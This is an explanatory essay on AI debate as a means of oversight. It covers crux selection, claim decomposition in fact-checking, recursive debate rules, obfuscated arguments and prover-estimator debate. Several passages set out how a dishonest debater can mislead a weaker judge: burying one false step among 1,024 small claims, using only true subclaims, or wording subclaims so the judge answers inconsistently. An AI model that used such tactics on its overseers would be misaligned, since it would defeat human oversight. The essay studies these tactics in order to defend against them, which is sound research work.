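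Before one game, the model predicted a disagreement over whether free throws would be decisive. One crux on which its forecasts actually differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Vague predictions explain some of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for more specific ones, the real overlap stayed at about 17%, and the shortfall shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4 only because the shuffled figure fell.

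Reading one finished forecast worked much better than naming cruxes in advance. Cruxes extracted from a single basketball forecast had an overlap of 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling. They fell 6.4 points short, while cruxes named in advance fell 26.8 points short of the same target. On Metaculus, reading one forecast did about as well as the shuffled baseline. Reading one forecast still misses a lot because it doesn't reveal what the others would have said.

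Several limitations make the exact figures less reliable. Most of the models were small. On Metaculus, the model that predicted the cruxes hadn't seen the search results the forecasts used, and repeating the predictions changed the shortfall by about ten points. To check whether cruxes were matched correctly, the researchers used labels from another language model rather than a person. Nobody tested whether the extracted cruxes help people decide.

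Another problem is that every crux counted equally, whether or not it would have changed a forecast. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts predicted the same winner. Two forecasts may differ on a team's turnovers and still predict that the team will win. Some of the "real" cruxes may therefore be misidentified disagreements, like the one about the passenger count. This doesn't explain the main result, because the mismatch was about as large in the 29 games where the forecasts differed on the winner. But a developer would still need to check which differences affect the forecast.

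### Choosing the point of clash

If these results carry over to debate, a developer shouldn't build a whole debate around the crux a model names when asked. It would be safer to have both debaters write out a full case first, then compare the cases and choose the crux. Several drafts from each side would be better than one. In the basketball experiment, comparing five of the nine forecasts was enough to find 61% of the distinct cruxes, and comparing seven was enough to find 83%. But Reber and colleagues compared forecasts from one model that was trying to be right, and opponents who are trying to win may differ in more predictable places.

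Once the differences are found, someone still has to choose which one to debate. Debaters assigned to opposite sides don't have sincere probabilities to report, so value of discrimination means little for them. The judge does have probabilities, so the debaters could each propose claims and the judge could estimate how much the answer to each would change the verdict. This would stop a debater from steering the exchange towards a claim that is easy to win but wouldn't affect the verdict.

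The judge has to settle what the motion means before doing this. The earlier figures for "AI will be bad for workers" were a 30% chance that the number of jobs will fall and a 70% chance that their quality will fall, with the two independent. On these figures, settling each question has the following value.

| What "bad for workers" means | Settling the number of jobs | Settling the quality of jobs |
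|---|---|---|
| Fewer or worse jobs | 0.12 bits | 0.48 bits |
| Fewer and worse jobs | 0.48 bits | 0.12 bits |

On the "or" reading, the judge should have Alice and Bob debate job quality, because a fall in quality is likely and would settle the motion. On the "and" reading, they should debate the number of jobs, because the judge expects that number to hold up, which would defeat the motion. If the judge chose the question on one reading but gave the verdict on the other, Alice and Bob would debate the question worth a quarter as much.

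## Splitting a compound claim into separate ones

Alice and Bob can debate the right question only after someone has separated the number of jobs from their quality. Automated fact-checkers routinely use a similar method, called **claim decomposition**. They break a text into short claims, look for evidence on each one and combine the results.

To measure how often language models get facts wrong, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies and split each one into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each). They then checked these facts against Wikipedia, which supported 58.3% of ChatGPT's. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been wrong about part of it.

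The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these come reasonably close to meeting the conditions, but a claim like "AI will be bad for workers" meets none of them.

### One sentence, two splits

Suppose a debater says, "AI is hollowing out work for young people." A typical system would process the sentence in five steps.

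1. *Select.* The system keeps whatever evidence could confirm or refute. "Hollowing out" is a metaphor, and a system that cut it as opinion would be left with "AI is affecting work for young people", which hardly anyone would dispute. Suppose it keeps the whole sentence.
2. *Split.* It breaks the sentence into separate claims.
3. *Restore context.* It rewrites each claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone, which is called **decontextualisation**. "Young people" might become "22- to 25-year-olds in the United States".
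4. *Verify.* It searches for evidence on each claim and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. *Combine.* It turns the separate verdicts into one verdict on the sentence.

The outcome depends on what "hollowing out work" means. It could mean that young people can't get into a profession, or that the profession still employs some of them but leaves them little skilled work to do.

| Claim | Split A: fewer openings | Split B: fewer openings and emptier jobs | Verdict |
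|---|---|---|---|
| Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is below that of their peers | Included | Included | Supported |
| Employers use AI in those jobs | Included | Included | Supported |
| The jobs that young people still get involve less skilled work | Left out | Included | Not supported |

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 19% employment gap, which supports the claim in the top row. Suppose the system also finds good evidence that employers use AI, but none on how skilled the remaining jobs are. If every part must have support, the sentence passes under split A and fails under split B.

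Both splits are defensible, and people and models sometimes split even plain factual text differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of these sentences and fewer in 18.

### Too little context, or too much

A short claim is easy to check, but it may no longer be the claim the speaker made. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A verifier could use a page about a different Ann Jansson to confirm that "Ann Jansson" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships.

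One test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share names, and a verdict counted as correct only if it rested on evidence about the right person. The verifier was right 68.7% of the time when given atomic facts, but only 22.4% of the time on claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, because it often found support in a page about a namesake. When the system added just enough detail to identify the person, accuracy rose to 74.7% overall and 38.8% on the unsupported claims.

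Adding detail can also make a claim harder to verify. If the claim describes Jansson as "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF", a page that doesn't give her birthday no longer fully supports it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend "molecular" facts, which stand alone but add as little detail as possible. In a separate test of two common rewriting methods, they found that 1.7% of claims from one and 9.6% from the other contained unnecessary detail that could make a verifier reject a true claim.

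Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose that context missing from a claim matters only if it would change the verdict on the claim. To test this, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both, and compare the verdicts. When they searched with Google, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of the claims extracted by their own system, Claimify, and for 12% to 13% of those extracted by three other systems. Some verdicts may have differed only because the two searches found different pages.

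In the sentence about young people, the phrase "in the jobs most exposed to AI" is context of this kind. Without it, the lack of widespread displacement would count against the claim. Whoever restores the context therefore also chooses which claim to test, and a debater could choose the version that is easiest to defend.

### The missing "because"

Neither split includes the claim that AI is *causing* the trouble. If young people's employment were low in exposed jobs and employers were using AI in those jobs, but the gap had another cause, every part would be true and the original sentence would still be false.

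Splitting a text into separate claims can lose the logical relationships between them, such as causes and contrasts. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) lists this among the errors that can turn a correct verdict on the whole text into an incorrect one. A related error, which *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls patchwork aggregation, arises when the evidence for different parts doesn't fit together. For example, one report might show that young people's employment fell in one country, and another that employers adopted AI in a different country. Each part has support, but neither report shows both happening in the same place.

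*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify the relationships between parts before it splits a sentence. For the sentence about young people, this would add a claim such as "Young people's employment in these jobs is lower because employers use AI." That claim can be true only if the other two are, so it nearly repeats the original sentence. Splitting is still useful because debaters who accept the employment gap and the use of AI can spend the rest of the debate on the cause.

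A model given correct verdicts on the parts of a claim may still misjudge the whole. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the evidence for it. Qwen3-14B then classified each rumour as true or false. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.564 when it was given only the rumour and the news articles, and 0.627 when it was given the annotators' verdict and evidence for every part.

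This is a small improvement for a model that had been told which parts were true. The link between the parts may explain some of the remaining errors. Others may have arisen because a third of the parts were unverified, or because the labels for whole rumours came from an earlier project and may not always have matched the labels for the parts.

### How the combining rule changes the verdict

Suppose a verifier scores how well the evidence supports each of the three claims in split B. The scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and any claim scoring above 0.5 counts as supported.

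| Rule | Result | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Every part must have support | The lowest score is 0.2 | Not supported |
| Harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply | 0.42 | Not supported |
| Most parts must have support | 2 of 3 | Supported |
| Average with equal weights | 0.67 | Supported |
| Average with 60% of the weight on skilled work | 0.48 | Not supported |
| One supported part is enough | The highest score is 0.9 | Supported |

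The evidence is the same in every row, but the rules depend on different readings of the sentence. Requiring every part to hold joins the parts with "and", while accepting any one part joins them with "or". The same choice determined whether Alice or Bob won the debate about workers, but here a programmer may have made it before anyone wrote the motion.

Fact-checking systems use most of these rules. *MiniCheck* (2024) counts a claim as supported only if all its parts are, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) flags a whole answer if one claim in it is unfaithful to the source. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead of the lowest score, because one mistake by the verifier can overturn a verdict that depends on the lowest score. FActScore reports the share of facts that are supported, and *VetScore* (2026), which checks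 answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes its rule in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule under which one refuted part refutes the whole.

Strict rules suit answers in which every statement should be true, but they become harder to pass as the number of parts grows. If a verifier recognises a true part 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a true claim passes 81% of the time with four parts and 60% with ten. With averages, adding trivially true parts can raise the score. Adding "AI exists" and "some young people have jobs" to split B, for example, would raise its share of supported parts from 67% to 80%.

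Some compound claims can't be split into parts joined by "and". *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust an AI agent's work, requires a claim to be equivalent to all of its parts taken together. This rules out splitting "AI will make jobs fewer or worse" into "AI will make jobs fewer" and "AI will make jobs worse", because someone who makes the original claim hasn't committed to either part. Other claims need a majority rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical study of debate, gives the example of a claim that rests on the published papers in a field, where the answer is whatever most of them support.

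Whoever poses the question should therefore write down the combining rule before anyone checks the parts.

### When splitting makes verdicts worse

Hu and colleagues found that whether a verifier does better on simple claims than on complicated ones depends on the verifier and the text. The figures below give balanced accuracy for FActScore-style splits. Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts.

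| Text | Verifier | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weak verifier slightly and hurt the stronger ones. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. If A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, splitting changes its performance by

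A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e).

Here k_o is the complexity of the original and k_d is the complexity of the parts, e is the chance of an error from a single search for evidence, and E is the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the extra searches. If e is 5% and E is 10%, splitting raises the overall accuracy of a weak verifier that judges 60% of whole texts and 75% of parts correctly from 57% to 67.5%. It lowers the overall accuracy of a strong verifier that judges 90% of whole texts and 93% of parts correctly from 85.5% to 83.7%.

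On this account, splitting should help long texts more than short ones, and Hu and colleagues found that it did. When they forced GPT-4o to split single sentences into nine parts, the F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.85. For nine-sentence passages, the score rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Finding and correcting errors in the splits repaired some of the damage. When a model did this for ChatGPT's answers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

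Later results are just as mixed. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verdicts on numerical claims worse, mainly because some of the subquestions concerned side issues and misled the model. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) found that its system became less accurate without splitting, and *MERMAID* (2026) reports that splitting helped by making searches more specific. In the study of rumours, the effect of splitting depended heavily on whether each part came with its own evidence. When Qwen3-14B had to rely on its own verdicts about the parts, it scored 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 when the same block of evidence followed every part. Without splitting, it had scored 0.564.

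Dey and Collomosse found one of the largest losses from splitting claims. They had models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on short claims fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, then recovered to 78.7% when the model also checked the evidence against the full claim. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had hurt performance, this second check recovered 53.2% of the loss. The check takes little effort, and a debate judge who has ruled on each part could do the same by rereading the motion before giving a verdict.

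Splitting can also improve the evidence a model cites. A model can correctly call a claim supported but cite evidence that doesn't support it. On one dataset, splitting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 67.4% to 51.4%, but the share of its "supported" verdicts whose cited evidence implied the claim rose from 29.7% to 72.5%. In debate training, a correct verdict based on the wrong evidence can reward a bad argument.

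Researchers have tried several ways of choosing how finely to split a claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a model to match the size of the claims to the verifier that will check them. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* lets a model either split a claim further or leave it whole and restate it in terms of the task. For example, "The reported bug has been resolved" might become a statement about what a particular loop in the program does. Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that smaller is better in itself, since there is no obvious place to stop. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists".

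A debate judge has a more natural stopping point for splitting claims. Two parts need separate verdicts if one could be true and the other false, and at least one is in dispute. Splitting further adds work and chances for error. Since the judge is usually weaker than the debaters, it may also be the kind of verifier that benefits from splitting, but these studies tested verifiers that read evidence, not judges who read arguments.

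### Splitting combined with debate

A few systems split a text and then have models debate the parts. To learn whether the splitting helps, an experimenter has to run an ablation, which means removing the splitting and leaving everything else in place.

*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. The system splits each question into at most eight claims. If the evidence for a claim looks weak, one model drafts a statement of the claim and another criticizes the draft. Without this debate, a measure of how well the evidence supports the answers fell from 0.889 to 0.770, slightly below the 0.780 of a simple system that only searches and answers. But Faria and colleagues never tested the system without the splitting. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), several models debate each claim from a longer answer. Its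 ablations remove the debate, the models' roles and the search engine, but they also keep the splitting.

CLAIR-Fin also has a weakness that matters for compound claims. It treats claims as independent of one another, and a causal claim skips the debate if a single passage of prose supports it. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerated causal claims are therefore the least likely to face an opponent. If a report merely asserted that AI had reduced young people's employment, the system could accept the causal claim, the most disputable part of the sentence, without a debate.

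*Debate as Reward* (2026) tested the effect of removing the splitting step. Its system trains a model to propose research ideas, and a panel of AI judges decides whether each proposal matches a reference idea. The panel includes an analyst, which breaks the ideas into components of their method, and a critic, which challenges the match. Precision, the share of accepted matches that were correct, was 0.780 without the analyst and 0.897 without the critic. Without the analyst, the panel tended to accept proposals that looked similar to the reference but worked differently.

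Accepting a match because of a superficial resemblance is close to claim conflation, so this is the most relevant evidence that splitting helps a debate. It is still indirect, because the components of a research method aren't claims that can be true or false. The ablations also used only 320 examples, and removing the analyst removed one model's analysis of each proposal as well as the splitting. A better control would keep the analyst but ask it to comment on the ideas without dividing them.

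### Noticing that a sentence has two readings

A system that doesn't detect an ambiguity will either pick one meaning without flagging it or copy the ambiguous word into the separate claims. For example, splitting "AI is hollowing out work for young people" into "young people's work is disappearing" and "AI is the cause" leaves both claims ambiguous, because "work" could mean jobs or tasks.

Claimify is designed to check a sentence for ambiguity before splitting it. A model assesses whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on one interpretation. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing, even from parts that are clear. Debate organizers could use the same label to send an ambiguous motion back to whoever wrote it.

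Claimify checks for only two kinds of ambiguity. One is an unclear reference, as in "They will update the policy next year." The other is unclear structure. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. "Hollowing out work" is ambiguous in a different way, because the words themselves can mean different things. Claimify's test of whether readers would agree on a meaning also requires a good estimate of how other people use words, which the people in the finch experiment didn't have.

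Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity, and they call for methods of doing so. They found that the source text implied 99.0% of the claims Claimify extracted. This suggests that Claimify rarely invents claims, but it is weaker evidence that Claimify rarely misreads them, because a language model did the check and might interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way as the model that extracted the claims.

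The AmbiEnt dataset, released in 2023, was an early attempt to test language models on sentences with several readings. For example, someone who says "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" may be breaking bad news or expressing a worry. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) turned AmbiEnt into 1,133 pairs, each with an ambiguous sentence and a version with just enough added to make one reading explicit.

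| Source of the ambiguity | Pairs |
|---|---|
| What the speaker is doing or implying | 621 |
| A word with several meanings | 305 |
| How far a word such as "every" or "not" reaches | 112 |
| Grammatical structure | 95 |

The kinds of ambiguity in the top two rows make up 82% of the pairs, and Claimify looks for neither. These proportions reflect how researchers built and filtered the collection, so they don't measure how common each kind is in debates. But a splitter that is very good at spotting unclear references and unclear grammar could still miss most of the ambiguity in a collection like this one.

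The pairs would make a good test for splitters. An experimenter could count how often a splitter flags the ambiguous version and how often it flags the clear one, since a splitter that flags everything is useless. For debate, the experimenter should also check whether the readings lead to different verdicts. Most sentences have a second reading that doesn't matter, and clarifying all of them would leave a judge no time for the arguments.

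Until someone runs such a test, a judge could have several models split the motion independently and compare the results. If one produced split A and another split B, the judge would see that the splits differ on whether skilled work is part of the claim, and could ask the motion's author. The models should come from different developers, since copies of one model might all produce split A.

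## Letting the verdict rest on one subclaim

A fact-checker who splits a claim has to judge every part and then combine the results. Debaters can spare the judge most of this work by saying which part they dispute. **Recursion** means narrowing a debate round by round to one disputed subclaim, whose outcome decides the whole debate. The judge can then examine that subclaim closely instead of weighing two long cases. But a subclaim can change meaning when taken out of context, and a correct verdict on it may not settle the motion.

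### The rules

Barnes and colleagues arrived at these rules in 2019.

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both write two to four subclaims in support of their side, at the same time.
3. Each then objects to the other's argument, either to a particular subclaim or to how the subclaims fit together.
4. Whoever faces an objection concedes or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
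5. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.
6. When the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds, or have no challenged objections left, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection added. The team had no rule for choosing which objection to pursue, so they made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a later version in which debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could have kept the debate going forever by returning to the same question.

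Barnes and colleagues weren't sure what a judge should conclude from a concession. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has an incentive to raise any objection with a better chance than that, and the honest debater may concede some of these objections just to avoid staking the debate on them.

### Nine primes up to twenty

In the team's example debate, Bob claims there are 9 primes up to 20. There are 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Alice objects, and the debate narrows to the numbers up to 10, where Bob claims five primes and Alice four. Bob supports his count by saying there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. His three are 2, 3 and 5, and his two are 5 and 7, so he has counted 5 twice.

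| What "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 3 | 2 | 5, but 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the lower end | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither end | 2 | 1 | 3, but 5 is missing |

No single meaning of "between" makes Bob's argument work. But as in the iceberg debate, he only has to defend the part that Alice challenges. If she challenges his count for 5 to 10, he includes both ends and names 5 and 7. If she says his two ranges overlap, he says the upper range starts after 5. In the example, Alice wins by cross-examining an earlier copy of Bob, who says that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10, so only 7 fits.

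### What a subclaim loses when it stands alone

When Bob's two counts appear side by side, a reader can see that he means to divide the numbers up to 10 into two parts, so 5 can belong to only one of them. If the judge sees only "There are two primes between 5 and 10", the judge can't tell whether to count 5, because the context that fixed the meaning of "between" was in the other subclaim.

Barnes and colleagues found that ambiguity became a particular problem once they introduced recursion. They think this is likely whenever someone isolates a small part of an argument. For example, in a debate about AI and work, "employment is falling" might refer in the first round to young people in a few occupations. A judge who sees only the last round would probably apply it to everyone.

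The rules allow the judge to read earlier rounds for context, but doing so uses up the time that recursion was supposed to save. Debaters could also put the context back into the subclaim, as some fact-checking systems do. That is easy with "two primes above 5 and up to 10", but many concepts need more room than the character limit allows.

### The right answer to a question that doesn't settle the motion

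Suppose "AI will be bad for workers" means that jobs will become fewer or worse, and Alice argues that both will happen. Bob objects that the number of jobs will not fall. Alice disputes this, and the rest of the debate is only about the number of jobs. The judge correctly decides that it will not fall and declares Bob the winner of the whole debate. But the original claim is still true if jobs get worse.

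With the earlier figures, there is a 30% chance that the number of jobs will fall and an independent 70% chance that their quality will. If the debate narrows to the number of jobs, even a judge who is always right about the number will give the wrong verdict on the motion when quality falls but the number doesn't. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the debate narrows to job quality instead, a judge who is always right about quality will give the wrong verdict only when the number falls but quality doesn't. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

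Alice could have avoided this by conceding that there will be no fewer jobs and arguing that they will be worse, which still supports the motion. But she would have had to notice that the objection was harmless before challenging it, and a debater who is sure of winning on the number of jobs may not ask whether the number matters.

Bob can also mislead the judge with subclaims that are all true, which leaves Alice no false subclaim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano's solution was to add a question to every argument: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? Alice can then accept all of Bob's employment figures and make this question the next topic.

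This focuses the debate on the right subclaim, but the judge still has to know what the motion means. For the physics puzzles, the team appointed a person to answer questions about the wording. This person didn't see the debate and so could not favour either side.

### Judging one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested how well people judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations to rebut them.

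Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations. Others assumed the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was on that assumption. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
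| Subclaims as well, one step at a time | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The figures are also biased upward, because the researchers set the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. When they required three-quarters of the estimates for each step to be above 50%, accuracy with subclaims fell to just under 60%. The researchers could not tell whether adding subclaims to the quotations had helped.

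Under this simpler rule, nine false claims passed every step. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges had conflated being glad that a film spread with being glad that its political message did. The rebutting expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no passage in the review stated what was missing.

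Missing context also caused mistakes. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and rebuttals were limited to 200 characters.

Judges in a recursive debate would face a similar task, but would see only the step the debaters chose. Ought's judges accepted every step for the nine false claims that passed, so no choice of step would have helped with those claims.

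### Errors that neither debater can find

Ought's longer arguments had about four steps each. When an argument is much longer, the debaters themselves may not know which step to challenge. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that it squirts further from one of them, and she couldn't find the mistake in this argument.

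Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of **obfuscated arguments**. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. Alice says it has factors other than 1 and itself, and cites a test that shows this without finding them. Bob says it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. Alice knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but if she could reliably tell which, she could factor the number, which nobody has managed.

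They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Bob picks a related statement A that seems about 50% likely, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In strict logic, exactly one of these subclaims is false, but Alice doesn't know which. Bob can split each of them again in a similar way. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false. If Alice has to guess at every step, her chance of reaching the false one is 1 in 1,024.

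A judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Bob can say that Alice's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as she says about his. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped for their physics puzzles, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater.

Clearer wording wouldn't solve this problem. Alice and Bob may understand every claim the same way and know they disagree about the conclusion, but be unable to find the step on which they should disagree.

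### Estimating the error instead of finding it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic an easier job. Bob only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice now makes the argument, so she is the one who might be trying to hide a mistake. The July 2026 revision works as follows.

1. Alice, the **prover**, answers the question. Bob, the **estimator**, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
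2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. For example, he can say that exactly one of four is false without saying which.
4. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and these answers determine whether the original claim comes out true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
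5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

If k rounds remain, Alice's reward is

a(v − p)/ρᵏ.

Here p is Bob's earlier probability, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. Alice's prediction, a, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". ρ depends on the kind of argument, as explained below. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start. On average, this reward is larger the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

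Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 75%. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, before scaling by ρ. Her expected gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says that 75% is too high, because she has hidden the mistake from herself as well as from Bob.

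An honest Alice who knows the answers does better. If Bob gives her true claim a probability of 10%, he can keep underrating her subclaims until the human judgement goes against him, or he can start telling the truth and contradict his earlier estimate. Either way, she then wins more than she lost in earlier rounds, because the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round.

### Which true arguments survive

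Honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is **stable**, meaning small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

Suppose a claim about a drug depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them found that the drug works. Overturning this majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The conclusion is therefore at most four times as likely to be wrong as any one study, so ρ is 4. But if an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100. Bob could then deny a true conclusion while giving each step only a 1% chance of being wrong, which is too little doubt for Alice to make much profit from.

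If no stable argument is available, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice can't expect to gain from a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail. An earlier version of their theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three co-authors found and corrected the error.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. But it can be hard to tell whether evidence is independent, as when two news reports rely on the same press release. Barnes replied that the method doesn't solve her original examples, because it rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate. For her, the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, since a judge could already stay safe by ignoring both. Her objection still applies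 to long chains of reasoning under the corrected definition, because a large ρ removes most of the saving over checking every step. The method looks more promising for questions that depend on many separate pieces of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes a simpler successor. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one could affect the conclusion.

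If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, and she is wrong that a majority do, Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed paper when he picks one at random from those she counts as support. If she says that 50 out of 99 support her, a single mistake could change the answer, so Bob rejects the argument without needing to know where the mistake is.

When a debate has several levels, these chances multiply. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1 in 64 in one debate and about 99% over 300 repetitions. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. The theory also includes a proof that no method can do fundamentally better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

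### Hidden errors and hidden meanings

Both methods address hidden errors, not ambiguity. The proofs assume that every subclaim has one right answer and that everyone has agreed how the answers combine. Given that agreement, Bob's way of picking a subclaim in the newer method prevents one of the failures described above.

Suppose Alice says that jobs will become worse but not fewer. Bob will always pick the subclaim that could overturn her answer. He will pick job quality if the motion means "fewer or worse" and the number of jobs if it means "fewer and worse". The debate therefore can't end on a subclaim that doesn't affect the verdict, but someone still has to choose between "or" and "and" beforehand.

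Stability also protects against an occasional misreading, since misunderstanding one study out of 99 will rarely change the majority. But suppose all 99 subclaims contain the word "employment", and the judge has a 40% chance of taking it in the wrong sense. That one mistake could make the judge wrong about all of them. With a ρ of 4, the upper limit on the chance of a wrong conclusion would be 160%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

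Alice also chooses how the subclaims are worded. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's explanation suggested that if people believe positively worded claims too readily, Alice could word subclaims so that the judge answers inconsistently. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic human errors were a big issue. Alice would have the same opportunity if the judge took "work" to mean hours in one subclaim and jobs in another.

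### Training small models to do it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. Small Llama models debated answers to reading comprehension questions about long passages, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to find claims where those probabilities were wrong.

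The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% during training, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Larger versions, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, also failed to improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the second had no direct connection to the first, so even a perfect judge of the final subclaim would have learned little about the original answer.

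Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, rather than to the size of the models. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The models they used are far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, and they kept the debates short to save computing power. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the method was designed to solve.

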